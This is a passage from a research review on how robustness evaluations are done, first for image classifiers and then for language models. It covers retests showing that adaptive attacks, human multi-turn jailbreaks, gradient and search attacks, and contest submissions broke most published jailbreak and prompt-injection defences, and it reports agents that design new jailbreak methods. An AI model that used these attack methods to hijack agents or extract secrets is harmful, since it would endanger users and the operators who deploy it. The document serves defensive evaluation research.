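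Guidelines also leave the hard part, tuning the attack, to the person who hopes it will fail. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that even papers that tried to follow the guidelines could get the evaluation wrong. They proposed AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that need no tuning. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and the fourth tries random changes without using gradients. The classifier counts as fooled on an image if any of the four succeeds.

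Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that involve no randomness. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. The one exception differed by 0.03 points. They also tested nine randomised models with a modified version of AutoAttack, and seven of those scores fell by more than 10 points.

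These results show what choosing among existing defences could achieve. Croce and Hein list 25 CIFAR-10 models that they tested at the 8/255 limit. The highest robust accuracy reported in the original papers was 68.7%, but that model scored 36.45% under AutoAttack, below Madry's older model. The model that did best under AutoAttack scored 59.53%, though its originally reported accuracy of 62.5% was only the third highest on the list. Switching from the first model to the second would have gained 23 points of measured robustness without any new defence. This is good evidence for the middle claim, at least in a field that already had some working defences.

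AutoAttack does not adapt its method to a particular defence, so it can still give a score that is too high. Croce and Hein themselves recommend it only as a minimum test. Tramèr and colleagues had concluded that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) challenges that conclusion with a program that assembles an attack for each defence out of reusable parts. In tests on 24 defences, the program found 3.0% to 50.8% more successful alterations than AutoAttack on ten, and did about as well or better on the rest.

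### A leaderboard with entry rules

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. An earlier site, RobustML, had relied entirely on volunteers to submit attacks on listed defences, and too few did. RobustBench runs AutoAttack on every entry as a baseline and invites outsiders to submit stronger attacks. If a submitted attack lowers a model's score, the leaderboard shows the lower score next to AutoAttack's.

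To enter, inventors must have a public paper and share the trained model, so that the organisers can run the test themselves. Inventors who have not yet shared the model can get a temporary listing, which the organisers mark as unverified. RobustBench also excludes three kinds of classifier:

- those whose gradients are generally zero
- those that use randomness when they classify a picture
- those that solve an optimisation problem for each picture before labelling it.

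Croce and colleagues say that defences of these kinds often make gradient-based attacks harder without adding much real robustness, and that no standard test measures them reliably. They acknowledge that excluding them could bias the leaderboard, since randomness can sometimes help. They chose to score fewer defences so that the scores would be reliable.

AutoAttack still overestimates the robustness of some permitted models. One had a published robust accuracy of 52.4%, which AutoAttack reduced to 18.50%. The attack without gradients had done much better than the three with gradients, which is a warning sign because gradients should help. When the organisers ran the gradient-free attack from 30 random starting points instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.40%. AutoAttack now gives a warning when this pattern occurs, and the organisers mark such entries as potentially unreliable.

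### How the scores rose

The table shows some of the leading CIFAR-10 models at the 8/255 limit. Croce and Hein measured the first two, and the figures for the others come from RobustBench. Madry's model is the starting point because it had held up in the 2018 retest, though by some accounts it was not the best of its time.

| Model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
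| Madry and colleagues, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% | Adversarial training |
| Carmon and colleagues, 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% | Adversarial training with extra data |
| Gowal and colleagues, October 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% | Adversarial training with extra data |
| Rebuffi and colleagues, March 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% | Adversarial training with extra data and changes to data augmentation |

Carmon's model had the best robust accuracy when AutoAttack appeared in March 2020. Gowal's model, which came out about seven months later in the same month as RobustBench, scored more than six points higher. Robust accuracy then rose by less than one point in the next five months. The March 2021 model got about 8% of unaltered pictures wrong, and small changes to the pixels could make it fail on another 26%.

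Rando and colleagues note that the problem was still largely unsolved in 2026. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust models with ordinary ones not trained for robustness. It reports that the newest robust models have come closer to ordinary models' accuracy on unaltered images, but a substantial gap remains, especially on harder datasets such as CIFAR-100. RobustBench lists only robust models, so its users could not easily see this gap.

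### What produced the gains

Every model in the table uses adversarial training, which dates from 2014, before any of these reforms. Croce and Hein found that the most robust defences of early 2020 were variations on Madry's version, and they singled out additional training data as a step forward. A year later, the best entries on RobustBench were still variants of it, with refinements such as extra data, stopping training early and averaging the network's parameters over time.

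It is harder to say how much each factor contributed. In March 2021, Rebuffi's team also entered a model that used computer-generated images instead of extra outside data. It scored 64.58%, two points below their best model, but the two networks also differed in depth, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data. Larger networks and more images both require more computing, and the leaderboard does not separate the effect of computing from the effects of network size and the number of images.

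Robust accuracy rose by about 22.5 points from Madry's model to the leading model in March 2021, but the later reforms can explain only part of that gain. More than 15 of those points had come by 2019, before AutoAttack or RobustBench existed. AutoAttack changed the published estimates for these models but did not make them more robust. The earlier retests could have contributed to the gain, since they ruled out most of the rivals to adversarial training and gave researchers a reason to concentrate on it.

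RobustBench may have helped with the later gains in a similar way. Croce and colleagues report that other researchers cited the leaderboard as the state of the art and used its collection of models to test new attacks. Rebuffi's and Gowal's teams used AutoAttack and another attack to evaluate their models. Researchers relied on the shared test, but they might have tried more data and larger networks even if it hadn't existed.

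Settling the matter would require comparing vision with a similar field that had the same task, data and computing but had not reformed its evaluations, and no such field exists. The case that better tests sped up progress in vision therefore rests on a plausible mechanism and the order of events. The retests did show that researchers had been wrong about dozens of defences, which is much firmer evidence for the weak claim that testing measures vulnerability accurately.

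There is also some evidence that better evaluation filtered out bad defences only slowly, if at all. Leading conferences accepted all thirteen of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues later broke, even though two rounds of retests had already taken place and, in many cases, the guidelines had already appeared.

### Attacks outside the benchmark

A model can do well on RobustBench and still fail against an attacker who changes the picture in a way the model wasn't tested on. Athalye and colleagues noted this weakness in Madry's defence in 2018, citing experiments by Sharma and Chen. The defence trained the model only on images in which the change to each pixel was capped, and this gave limited robustness when the attacker's changes were measured differently, for example by their total size over the whole picture. An attacker could also rotate the picture, shift its colours or cover part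 of it with a printed patch.

Robustness to one kind of change carries over to some others. Croce and colleagues found that models with better robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also tended to be more accurate on several related datasets. Many robust models were also more accurate than ordinary ones on images with naturally occurring problems such as noise and blur. But nobody had searched for the worst possible noise or blur, so these results describe average performance and don't show how the models would perform against an attacker.

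The main score also leaves out some side effects of robust training. Several methods made models worse at recognising that a picture belonged to none of the classes they were trained on. Robust accuracy also varied widely between classes and was especially low for deer, so a model could have a serious weakness on one kind of picture that the average did not show.

Real attackers may have no reason to keep their changes small. Someone trying to get a malicious program past a detector can rewrite as much of the program as they like, as long as it still does its job. Carlini and colleagues still consider tests with a pixel limit useful. They think a model that fails under this narrow threat model will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones too, although passing proves much less. The RobustBench paper likewise says that a good score does not guarantee safety in real use.

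### What language models lack

Much of this progress depended on the task having a definite right answer and a limit on the attacker, both of which jailbreaks generally lack. It also depended on strong, efficient automated attacks, which researchers still lack for language models. Schwinn and colleagues report that a few principles, such as averaging gradients over random choices, were enough to break most vision defences. For language models, they find that the old best practices are generally not enough and that adapting an attack to a defence takes considerable human effort.

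The lack of such attacks is also a problem for adversarial training. This method worked for images because projected gradient descent could generate strong attacks throughout training, within a well-understood limit.

RobustBench's rules would also be hard to apply to language models. Its organisers need the trained model, which companies usually keep private for their most capable systems, and most language models would fail its rule against randomness. A comparable leaderboard for language models would have to be limited to open models under artificial restrictions, or accept systems that its standard attack could not test properly.

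## Published language-model defences retested with stronger attacks

Researchers retesting language-model defences had no equivalent of projected gradient descent, the reliable search that needs little compute and broke most defences for image classifiers. They had to use human attackers or adapt slower automated attacks to each defence. From 2024 on, they still broke most of the defences they tried, including many that had looked almost perfect in their inventors' tests. A few defences have held up so far. These matter most to the middle claim, since a developer can choose a good defence only if one exists.

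### Human testers in 2024

In 2024, researchers often tested jailbreak defences on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests and automated attacks. Most of those attacks used a single message, whereas a real user can keep talking. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) asked experienced testers to attack four defences through a chat window, as an ordinary user would. Up to three testers tried each of 240 requests, working separately for at most 30 minutes each. A human reviewer and a judge model then checked the answers.

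The testers succeeded on more than 70% of requests against defences for which automated attacks had published success rates below 10%. Li and colleagues also ran six automated attacks on the three defences with public code, and counted a request as a success if any of the six worked. The testers' success rate was still 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than this combined rate.

The automated results could also have led a developer to choose the wrong defence. CYGNET, a closed system from Gray Swan, resisted automated attacks better than RR, a related public defence, and its inventors had reported an attack success rate of zero. But the testers broke CYGNET on 70.4% of requests, more often than they broke RR.

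The testers had two advantages over the programs: they were human and could hold a conversation. About 92% of their successful attacks on these requests took more than one message. Li and colleagues did not limit any testers to a single message, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two advantages. They advise caution in comparing the human and automated rates.

### Tailored attacks on agents

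*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) retested eight defences against prompt injection. Some try to detect injected instructions, others change the text the model reads, for example by repeating the user's request at the end, and one trains the model to ignore injections. The attacker had full access to the model and the defence, and used gradients to search for a string of text that would hijack the agent and get past the defence. Against each defence, the attack succeeded in more than half of 100 test cases.

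Tailoring attacks to the defence made them much more effective. One of the eight defences filters out improbable-looking text. With this filter on, a string optimised only against the undefended agent succeeded in 24% of cases, while one optimised against both the agent and the filter succeeded in 76%. A trained detector flagged 61% of ordinary injections, but only 1% of the tailored ones on one agent and 10% on the other.

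Both agents ran on small open models. Zhan and colleagues attacked each defence alone, though they accept that combined defences might be stronger. Their attacks succeeded more often against the defended agents than ordinary injections had against undefended ones. The defended agents faced a much stronger attack, so this difference doesn't mean that the defences did harm. To measure how much a defence helps, a tester has to attack the undefended agent equally hard.

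CAISI, which was called the US AI Safety Institute when it began its agent tests, attacked a commercial model rather than a published defence. It developed its new attacks in a simulated office, but they also worked in the travel, chat and banking environments, so a real attacker may not need to know much about the setting. Staff also spent several days repairing and extending the test environment. They added more serious goals, such as making the agent download and run a program from an unknown address, and frequently got the agent to carry them out.

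### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

The largest retest came in October 2025, from Nasr and colleagues, whose authors include staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They chose twelve recent, well-known defences of four kinds:

- Prompting defences add protective text. Spotlighting marks off the untrusted material so that the model can tell it apart from its instructions, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO uses an automated search to find wording that discourages harmful answers.
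- Training defences (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign) fine-tune the model on examples of attacks.
- Filtering defences put a separate classifier before or after the model. The four were Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
- Secret-knowledge defences rely on something the attacker is assumed not to know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a hidden key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats a failure as a sign of injection. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if it takes the same actions.

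Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attack: gradients, reinforcement learning, a search in which a language model rewrites earlier attempts, and human attackers. For each defence, they chose the kinds they thought most likely to work. They used the search and human attackers on the eight defences they tested in AgentDojo. They used reinforcement learning on the other four, and added gradients for RPO.

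Most of the twelve defences originally had reported attack success rates near zero. MetaSecAlign's, for instance, was 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks. The table gives the rates that Nasr and colleagues measured on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, first with one fixed attack and then with the search, which could query the system up to 800 times per scenario. The last column shows how many ordinary AgentDojo tasks the agent completed. The agent ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, except in the MetaSecAlign test, because MetaSecAlign is itself a modified Llama model.

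| Defence | Kind | Fixed attack succeeded | Search succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Prompting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 5% | 96% | 73% |
| Protect AI | Filtering | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | Filtering | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | Filtering | 28% | 90% | 59% |
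| PIGuard | Filtering | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| MELON | Secret knowledge | 0% | 89% | 58% |

The other four defences did no better. Attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded on 98% of HarmBench requests against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers. They also succeeded in every case against StruQ, where the attacker only had to make the model print a set phrase. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker made the model do a different task from the one it was given, and the detector missed the attack every time.

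PIGuard resisted the attacks best, but with it the agent completed barely half as many ordinary tasks as it did without a defence. A filter that blocks a lot of harmless material will also block some attacks. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the filters would resist even this well if developers tuned them to raise few enough false alarms for practical use.

OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini is the clearest example of what the fixed attack missed. The fixed attack never succeeded against this model, with or without a defence, while the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios without a defence and in between 47% and 81% with a defence. A developer relying on the fixed attack would have concluded that the model was safe and that all the defences were equally good.

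Choosing GPT-5 Mini with no defence would have lowered the search's success rate more than adding any defence in the table to Gemini, except PIGuard. The agent would also have completed almost as many ordinary tasks, at 72%. The better test can therefore help a developer choose a model, but an agent that an attacker can hijack in three out of four scenarios is still not safe.

The twelve results can't be used to rank the defences. Where they could, Nasr and colleagues tested each defence on the benchmark its inventors had used, and they warn that the numbers are not necessarily comparable between defences. Even the eight defences they tested on AgentDojo are hard to rank, because they ran the search only once per scenario and its results vary a lot from run to run. They expect more parallel attempts would raise the success rate against GPT-5 Mini. A high success rate is enough to refute a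 claim of robustness, but a lower one may be due only to chance in the search.

### A contest with more than 500 participants

For the human attacks, Nasr and colleagues held an online contest with $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges. Participants wrote text that the agent would encounter while working, then watched what it did. They did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. Between them, they beat every challenge.

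Of 29 scenarios that both attempted, the participants together succeeded in all and the automated search in 69%. This comparison favours the participants, because hundreds of them could try each scenario and the search had a single run. Only three participants attempted all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than it.

Most submissions failed, so counting success per submission gives a very different impression. When MELON protected one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4% of submissions succeeded, compared with 11.1% without it. That reduction could help against casual attackers, but an attacker who finds one submission that works can reuse it.

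These submission rates are also poor evidence of how much a defence helps. In another challenge, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash without a defence and 23.8% with the PromptGuard filter on. The filter is unlikely to have made the agent easier to hijack. More likely, participants differed in skill and effort, which Nasr and colleagues give as a general problem with such figures. Some may also have submitted the same kind of attack repeatedly.

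### How realistic the attacker was

One objection to this kind of test is that real attackers don't have unlimited computing power or full knowledge of the defence. Nasr and colleagues reply that they were testing whether each defence works, not how hard it is to break. Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power, so that the test measures the defence and not the attacker's limitations. They accept that a defence may rely on the amount of computing power needed to break it, as encryption does, but only if that amount is beyond current technology, and not just a day's work for a cluster of graphics processors.

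In their data, successful searches usually took few queries, which answers part of the objection more directly. The median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and the defence. PIGuard raised it from 13 to 46 on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a small increase for an attacker with an automated search. But these medians leave out the scenarios in which the search failed, so they understate how many queries it takes to attack the more resistant systems.

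Attacks also often succeeded without full knowledge of the defence. On a Llama model protected by MELON, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without information about the defence and in 95% with the paper and the code. The contest participants had no such information.

The objection is stronger when applied to feedback. The search used the agent's responses and, for the filters, the filter's confidence that the text was an attack. An attacker who emails a stranger's assistant normally sees neither. They could practise on their own copy if the product is on sale or the defence is public, but a company could make this harder by keeping its filter private and watching for repeated attempts. For the reinforcement-learning attacks, Nasr and colleagues also used a private model with no safety training and ran 32 sessions of five attempts for each target, which few amateurs could do.

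The reply is therefore good enough for judging whether a defence should be called robust. A company deciding whether to buy a filter instead wants to know how much it will hinder the attackers the company actually faces. Nasr and colleagues did not try to measure that, and they agree that filters can usefully block unsophisticated attacks.

### Defences that held

Nasr and colleagues did not test plan-then-execute defences such as CaMeL, in which the agent decides which actions to take before it reads any outside material, so injected text cannot add new ones. They left these out because the attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They add that such defences suit only some tasks and make the agent noticeably less useful. Still, their result does not cover this obvious way to resist prompt injection.

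*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks for each defence, did include systems that restrict what an agent can do. It tested ten defences, five of which kept the success rate of fixed attacks close to zero on an agent running GPT-4o mini. The adaptive attack got through all five except Progent, which checks each action against a policy that a language model writes for the task.

A second test also failed to break Progent. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a standard attack succeeded 4.2% of the time against Progent, and an attack written by hand for it succeeded 2.6% of the time. The lower figure suggests that the handwritten attack was weak, and it should not count in Progent's favour, since an attacker could use the standard attack instead. Still, Progent's inventors found similar rates with their own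 adaptive attacks, and three separate attempts have now failed to do much better than 4% or, in the case of *AutoDojo*, to match its success against other defences. Progent needs extra calls to a language model, which adds expense and delay.

*AutoDojo* provides some of the best evidence from language models for the middle claim. A developer relying on the fixed attacks could not have told the five defences apart and would probably have picked one that fails. The adaptive test identified the one that held up, much as AutoAttack identified the better classifiers in 2020.

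Another success came from the much narrower task of protecting secrets in a model's instructions. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that tried to extract such secrets over hundreds of rounds, making more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. An output filter written in ordinary code, which checked each reply before the user saw it, let no secret through in 15,000 attacks. A developer who knows the password can write code to look for it, but it would be much harder to write such a check for dangerous chemistry.

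### Who can afford a retest

In 2025, Schwinn and colleagues predicted that cost would keep outsiders from retesting language-model defences the way outsiders had retested more than 50 vision defences. They promised to review their arguments at least a year after publication.

This prediction now looks too pessimistic. Zhan's university team retested eight defences and Nasr's group twelve in the same year, and *AutoDojo* added ten in 2026. Some defences appear in more than one retest, so the totals overlap. Schwinn and colleagues were right that gradient attacks take a lot of computation. The best-known one sends 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, to find a single short string. Zhan and colleagues used attacks of this type on small models, with 100 test cases. Nasr and colleagues' search typically needed fewer than 100 queries to the target, because a capable language model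 suggested the changes. Their retest still depended on a large contest and on researchers from several leading companies.

If AI agents could carry out the whole retest, the cost would fall much further. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether they could, using defences for image classifiers, where success is easy to check. They gave agents the code of 75 defences and counted a defence as broken if the attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to less than half. An agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of 24 defences that Google had rewritten as teaching exercises, but only 13% of 51 defences in their original research code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the originals. The attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model.

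Many of the agents' failures had little to do with security. The agents broke none of the 16 defences written for an old version of a programming library, because they kept calling functions that version didn't have. The human researchers had similar trouble. Carlini and colleagues started with 211 suitable papers that had public code, but most of the defences would not run after a few hours of work, and they ended up with 46 papers. Retesting a defence takes a lot of work partly because somebody has to get it running before they can attack it.

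Those agents ran on models from early 2025 or earlier. More recent agents can design new attacks as well as apply known ones. In *Claudini* (2026), agents received a library of existing attack methods and a fixed computing budget, and worked without human help to design better methods. Their methods outperformed all 30-plus existing methods in tests of jailbreaking and prompt injection. Some methods that the agents had developed on unrelated models also worked against MetaSecAlign. The paper proposes testing every new defence with at least this kind of automated research before anyone trusts it. The agents had access to the target model's parameters, so the proposal fits open models better than commercial ones.

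### Turning a retest into a benchmark

Some researchers now routinely test their own defences with adaptive attacks. *AttriGuard* (2026), for example, presents a defence for agents and tests it with a search that has a description of the defence and 200 attempts at each case. It is less clear that such tests can produce scores others can compare and trust, as RobustBench did for image classifiers.

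An adaptive attack can fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. *RAISED* (2026) presents a training method against prompt injection and describes an attempt to test it with a published adaptive attack. For most combinations of model and defence, the attack never achieved even a partial success, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper could have reported this as an attack success rate of zero, but it rightly does not count the result as robustness and claims protection only against fixed attacks.

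Adaptive attacks also differ greatly in strength. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) retested a group of defences on a small open model, counting only the most successful attack against each. The average success rate rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. The success rate was at most 50% against PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, whereas Nasr and colleagues had reached 96% against MetaSecAlign. A defence can therefore appear moderately robust in one adaptive test and fail almost completely in another. The two tests used different models and attacks, so the lower figures don't show that these defences have improved.

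The tests differ partly in their attack budgets. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the attacker ten rounds to refine a misleading pop-up window, compared with 200 tries in *AttriGuard* and the 800 queries that Nasr and colleagues allowed. *AutoPI* (2026) reports the share of scenarios broken at each budget instead of a single figure, so readers can pick the budget that matches the attacker they are worried about.

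*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes a single score that accounts for the attacker's effort. A jailbreak that works immediately counts in full, and each additional step lowers the score by more than the one before. This might suit a service that blocks users after a few suspicious messages. It would be misleading for a universal jailbreak, which may take a long time to find but takes almost no effort to reuse.

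Finally, a score depends on how capable the attacking model is, and attacking models keep improving. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) used a range of Google's Gemini models as attackers and found that attacker strength affected the results. The most robust model tested, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the strongest attacker, another copy of Argon, could make 150 queries, and 66% at the full budget. The paper also reports that earlier adaptive attacks were hard to compare because few had code that others could run. One attack with public code broke two of 80 scenarios, while the paper's own attack broke six with only 25 queries. A benchmark built on the older attack would have made the same system look safer, and one built on today's best attacker will need to be rerun when a better attacker is available.

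## Experiments on prompts, settings, sampling and judges

A stronger attacker can raise the measured attack success rate of an unchanged model. The score can also change with the number of prompts, the software settings, the number of responses the tester samples, and the judge that grades those responses. Researchers have measured the effect of each.

### Three benchmarks from 2024

Much of this work corrects or builds on three public jailbreak benchmarks from 2024. *HarmBench* (2024) was designed for broad coverage, comparable results and reliable scoring. It ran 18 kinds of attack against 33 models and released its own classifier as a judge. Its 400 requests range from cybercrime to chemical weapons, and *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) notes that some are set in a realistic context, which makes jailbreaks more likely to succeed.

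Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) put more weight on reproducibility in *JailbreakBench*. They paired 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones on the same topics, standardised the test settings, published the attack prompts and set up a leaderboard using RobustBench's code. They did not prescribe which attacks to use, because they expected attackers to adapt them to each defence.

Souly, Lu, Bowen and colleagues (2024) argued in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that jailbreak papers often exaggerate how well jailbreaks work. They found that jailbreaks which get past a model's safety training also tend to make it less capable, so it may comply with a request and still produce nothing useful. Their benchmark, StrongREJECT, has 313 requests for specific harmful information, and its judge scores how useful the answer is.

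### The number of prompts

If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the measured success rate is 50%, but Beyer and colleagues calculate a 95% confidence interval of 41.7% to 58.3% for the rate on new prompts of the same kind. The interval narrows with the square root of the number of prompts, so halving its width takes about 600 prompts.

Many tests use fewer than 150 prompts. JailbreakBench has only 100 harmful requests, and researchers often run only part of a benchmark to save computing. Beyer and colleagues list papers that used 40, 50, 100 and 159 prompts, and say that many papers explain the selection poorly or not at all. With 20 successes in 40 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 34% to 66%. Using a subset also saves the field as a whole less computing than it seems to, because the next team has to rerun every older method on its own selection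 to make a fair comparison.

When prompts resemble each other, results are more uncertain than the number of prompts suggests. HarmfulQA, for example, contains runs of twenty prompts that differ only in the harmful goal. Most prompt sets contain short, single-message requests in English, so they provide little evidence about long conversations or other languages.

Beyer and colleagues applied this arithmetic to a 2024 claim by Guan and colleagues that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 refused more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones than other leading models. Using a chart in Guan's paper, Beyer's team estimated scores on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous. o1 answered 232 correctly and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 222. If the two models were equally good, a gap of that size would still occur about 12% of the time, so the difference is not statistically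 significant at the usual 5% level.

The original claim still stands because Guan and colleagues also had larger private test sets, but outsiders with only the public sets could not have confirmed it. Beyer's calculation also treats the two models' answers as independent, although both models answered the same questions. Comparing the models question by question might have been more sensitive, but that requires the individual answers, which a chart does not show.

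### Small changes of settings

Beyer and colleagues tested the effect of settings by running GCG on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with 100 HarmBench requests, then changing one detail at a time. GCG, the best-known gradient attack, adds a string of text to a request and repeatedly alters that string. The researchers counted an attack as successful if any version of the string worked.

| Set-up | Requests broken |
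|---|---|
| Reference version | 77% |
| Chat template from the software library Hugging Face instead of Meta's | 85% |
| Looser filter for impossible inputs, from an existing tool | 78% |
| Unusual characters allowed | 73% |
| Model parameters stored at lower precision | 71% |
| No system message | 47% |

A chat template is the format that separates the user's words from the model's, and a system message is a standing instruction placed before the conversation. Beyer and colleagues consider every version in the table an honest attempt that a researcher might make. With a system message, the result ranged from 71% to 85%.

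Some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance, since each figure comes from only 100 requests, but the drop to 47% is much too large for chance to explain. A tester who forgot the system message would have judged the model far safer than it looked with the message included.

Some errors that affect an attack's measured success rate are very hard to notice. Llama 2 begins each reply with a token for a blank space, which disappears when the software turns tokens back into text. GCG succeeded on 91% of requests when Beyer and colleagues accounted for this token, but on 63% when they ignored it, because the attack then optimised for the wrong target. A researcher who made this mistake while testing a new defence could easily have credited the defence with the drop.

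Other bugs make a model look weaker than it is. GCG works on tokens, but users can only send text, and some token sequences do not correspond to any text. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a set of testing tools from the same Munich group, found that existing filters had missed such sequences in 94% of 3,000 runs. They were usually a small share of the candidates, but in some cases they made up as much as 15% of those that had passed the filters.

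The attack's goal can also bias comparisons between models. Many automated attacks try to make the model begin its reply with a set phrase of agreement. A model that would naturally agree in different words is harder to push towards that phrase, so it appears more robust than it is. A model can also begin with the phrase and then refuse.

### One response or thousands

Most jailbreak tests use greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token, so each prompt gives one fixed response. JailbreakBench does this to keep its results reproducible, and by default it stops each response after 150 tokens.

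Greedy decoding can hide harmful responses that are less likely than a refusal. Suppose a model refuses a prompt nine times in ten and gives a harmful answer the tenth time. A greedy test will probably record a refusal and count the attack as failed, but a user who keeps sending the prompt will soon get the harmful answer. Beyer and colleagues cite experiments by Hughes and colleagues in which drawing more responses to the same prompt consistently raised the attack's success rate.

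Greedy decoding can also overstate the success of a single attack prompt, because a prompt that works under it may fail much of the time when the model samples tokens as it does in ordinary use. Beyer and colleagues therefore want testers to draw several responses under realistic conditions and judge each one. They also want testers to give judges the whole response, because its length affects the success rate and papers have no common rule for where to cut it off.

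Drawing more responses also raises the chance that the judge will wrongly flag at least one harmless response. The judge behind the *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which combines three evaluators, wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless responses when checked against human labels. At that rate, if errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 50% for 30 harmless responses and about 99% for 200. The true figures may be lower because real errors tend to cluster on particular requests.

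This matters because many attacks count as successful on a request if the judge flags even one response. One of them, Best-of-N, makes small random changes to a request and tries up to 10,000 versions. GCG usually searches for one good prompt and tests it once. Beyer and colleagues say papers must keep these two set-ups separate. They ask researchers who use many attempts to account for the judge's false positives and, where possible, check the flagged responses by hand.

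The two set-ups also differ in how practical they are for a real attacker. Thousands of nearly identical requests take little effort to generate, but a company can spot them. A carefully prepared prompt takes more computing beforehand but may then need only one query. *AdversariaLLM* records the effort of finding a prompt separately from the effort of sampling responses to it, so readers can work out which attack suits which attacker.

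### Judges that disagree

Chao and colleagues compared six judges before choosing one. They used 200 responses to jailbreak prompts, labelled by three experts who agreed about 95% of the time, and 100 harmless examples. A rule-based judge matched the experts' verdict 56% of the time and HarmBench's classifier 78.3%. GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B both scored above 90%. HarmBench's classifier wrongly flagged 26.8% of the harmless responses, many of them answers to innocent questions on dangerous-sounding topics.

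They chose Llama-3-70B as the judge because it was nearly as accurate as GPT-4 and anyone could download it. They barred entrants from using it to develop attacks or defences, so that nobody could tune a method to the judge.

Different types of judge seem to make different mistakes. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) used 596 human-labelled responses and found that a dedicated classifier caught 97.4% of successful jailbreaks, but about one in six of the responses it flagged was not a successful jailbreak. General chat models used as judges tended to make the opposite mistake, missing jailbreaks that had succeeded.

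Beyer and colleagues ran ten attacks on 25 models and had both HarmBench's classifier and StrongREJECT's judge grade 5,269,564 responses. StrongREJECT's judge consistently reported fewer successes, as its stricter definition would suggest. The gap between the two judges varied by up to 25% for specific attacks and 24% across models, even among four models derived from the same Mistral 7B. If a judge were too strict by the same amount everywhere, the scores would be wrong but the rankings would hold. Because the gap varies, a defence could look better than its rival under one judge and worse under the other.

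Beyer and colleagues had no human labels for these responses, so the comparison cannot show which judge was more accurate. Some of the disagreement may come from the two definitions of success rather than from mistakes. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six scoring methods and chose to count partial successes. It used the same language model for five of the methods, because a method's scores can change with the model behind it.

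The comparison between o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet includes human labels. By the automated judge's labels, o1 correctly refused 87.5% of StrongREJECT's harmful requests and Claude 78.9%, a gap that would arise by chance only about 0.4% of the time. By the human labels, the figures were 92% and 90%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The automated scores were too low for both models, but by much more for Claude.

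### Checking the judges by hand

The largest human check so far is *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), by Leo Schwinn and others. They attacked four open models with five methods, using 100 HarmBench requests. They and a group of hired labellers then graded 6,642 of the responses from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and counted scores of 3 or more as harmful. The labellers judged whether the model complied, not whether the instructions it gave would work.

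StrongREJECT's judge had already flagged all 6,642 of these responses as harmful. People judged only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. The other 5,205 were refusals, evasions or irrelevant text. The paper attaches its percentages to the wrong counts.

The researchers then tested four other judges, including HarmBench's classifier, on equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. Many of the results were close to the 50% accuracy expected from guessing. HarmBench's classifier was right 45% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B's responses to plain requests and 58% of the time on those of a larger model, Gemma-27B. Changing the threshold for flagging a response did not help much. One judge, JailJudge, scored a harmful response from Llama-3.1-8B higher than a harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

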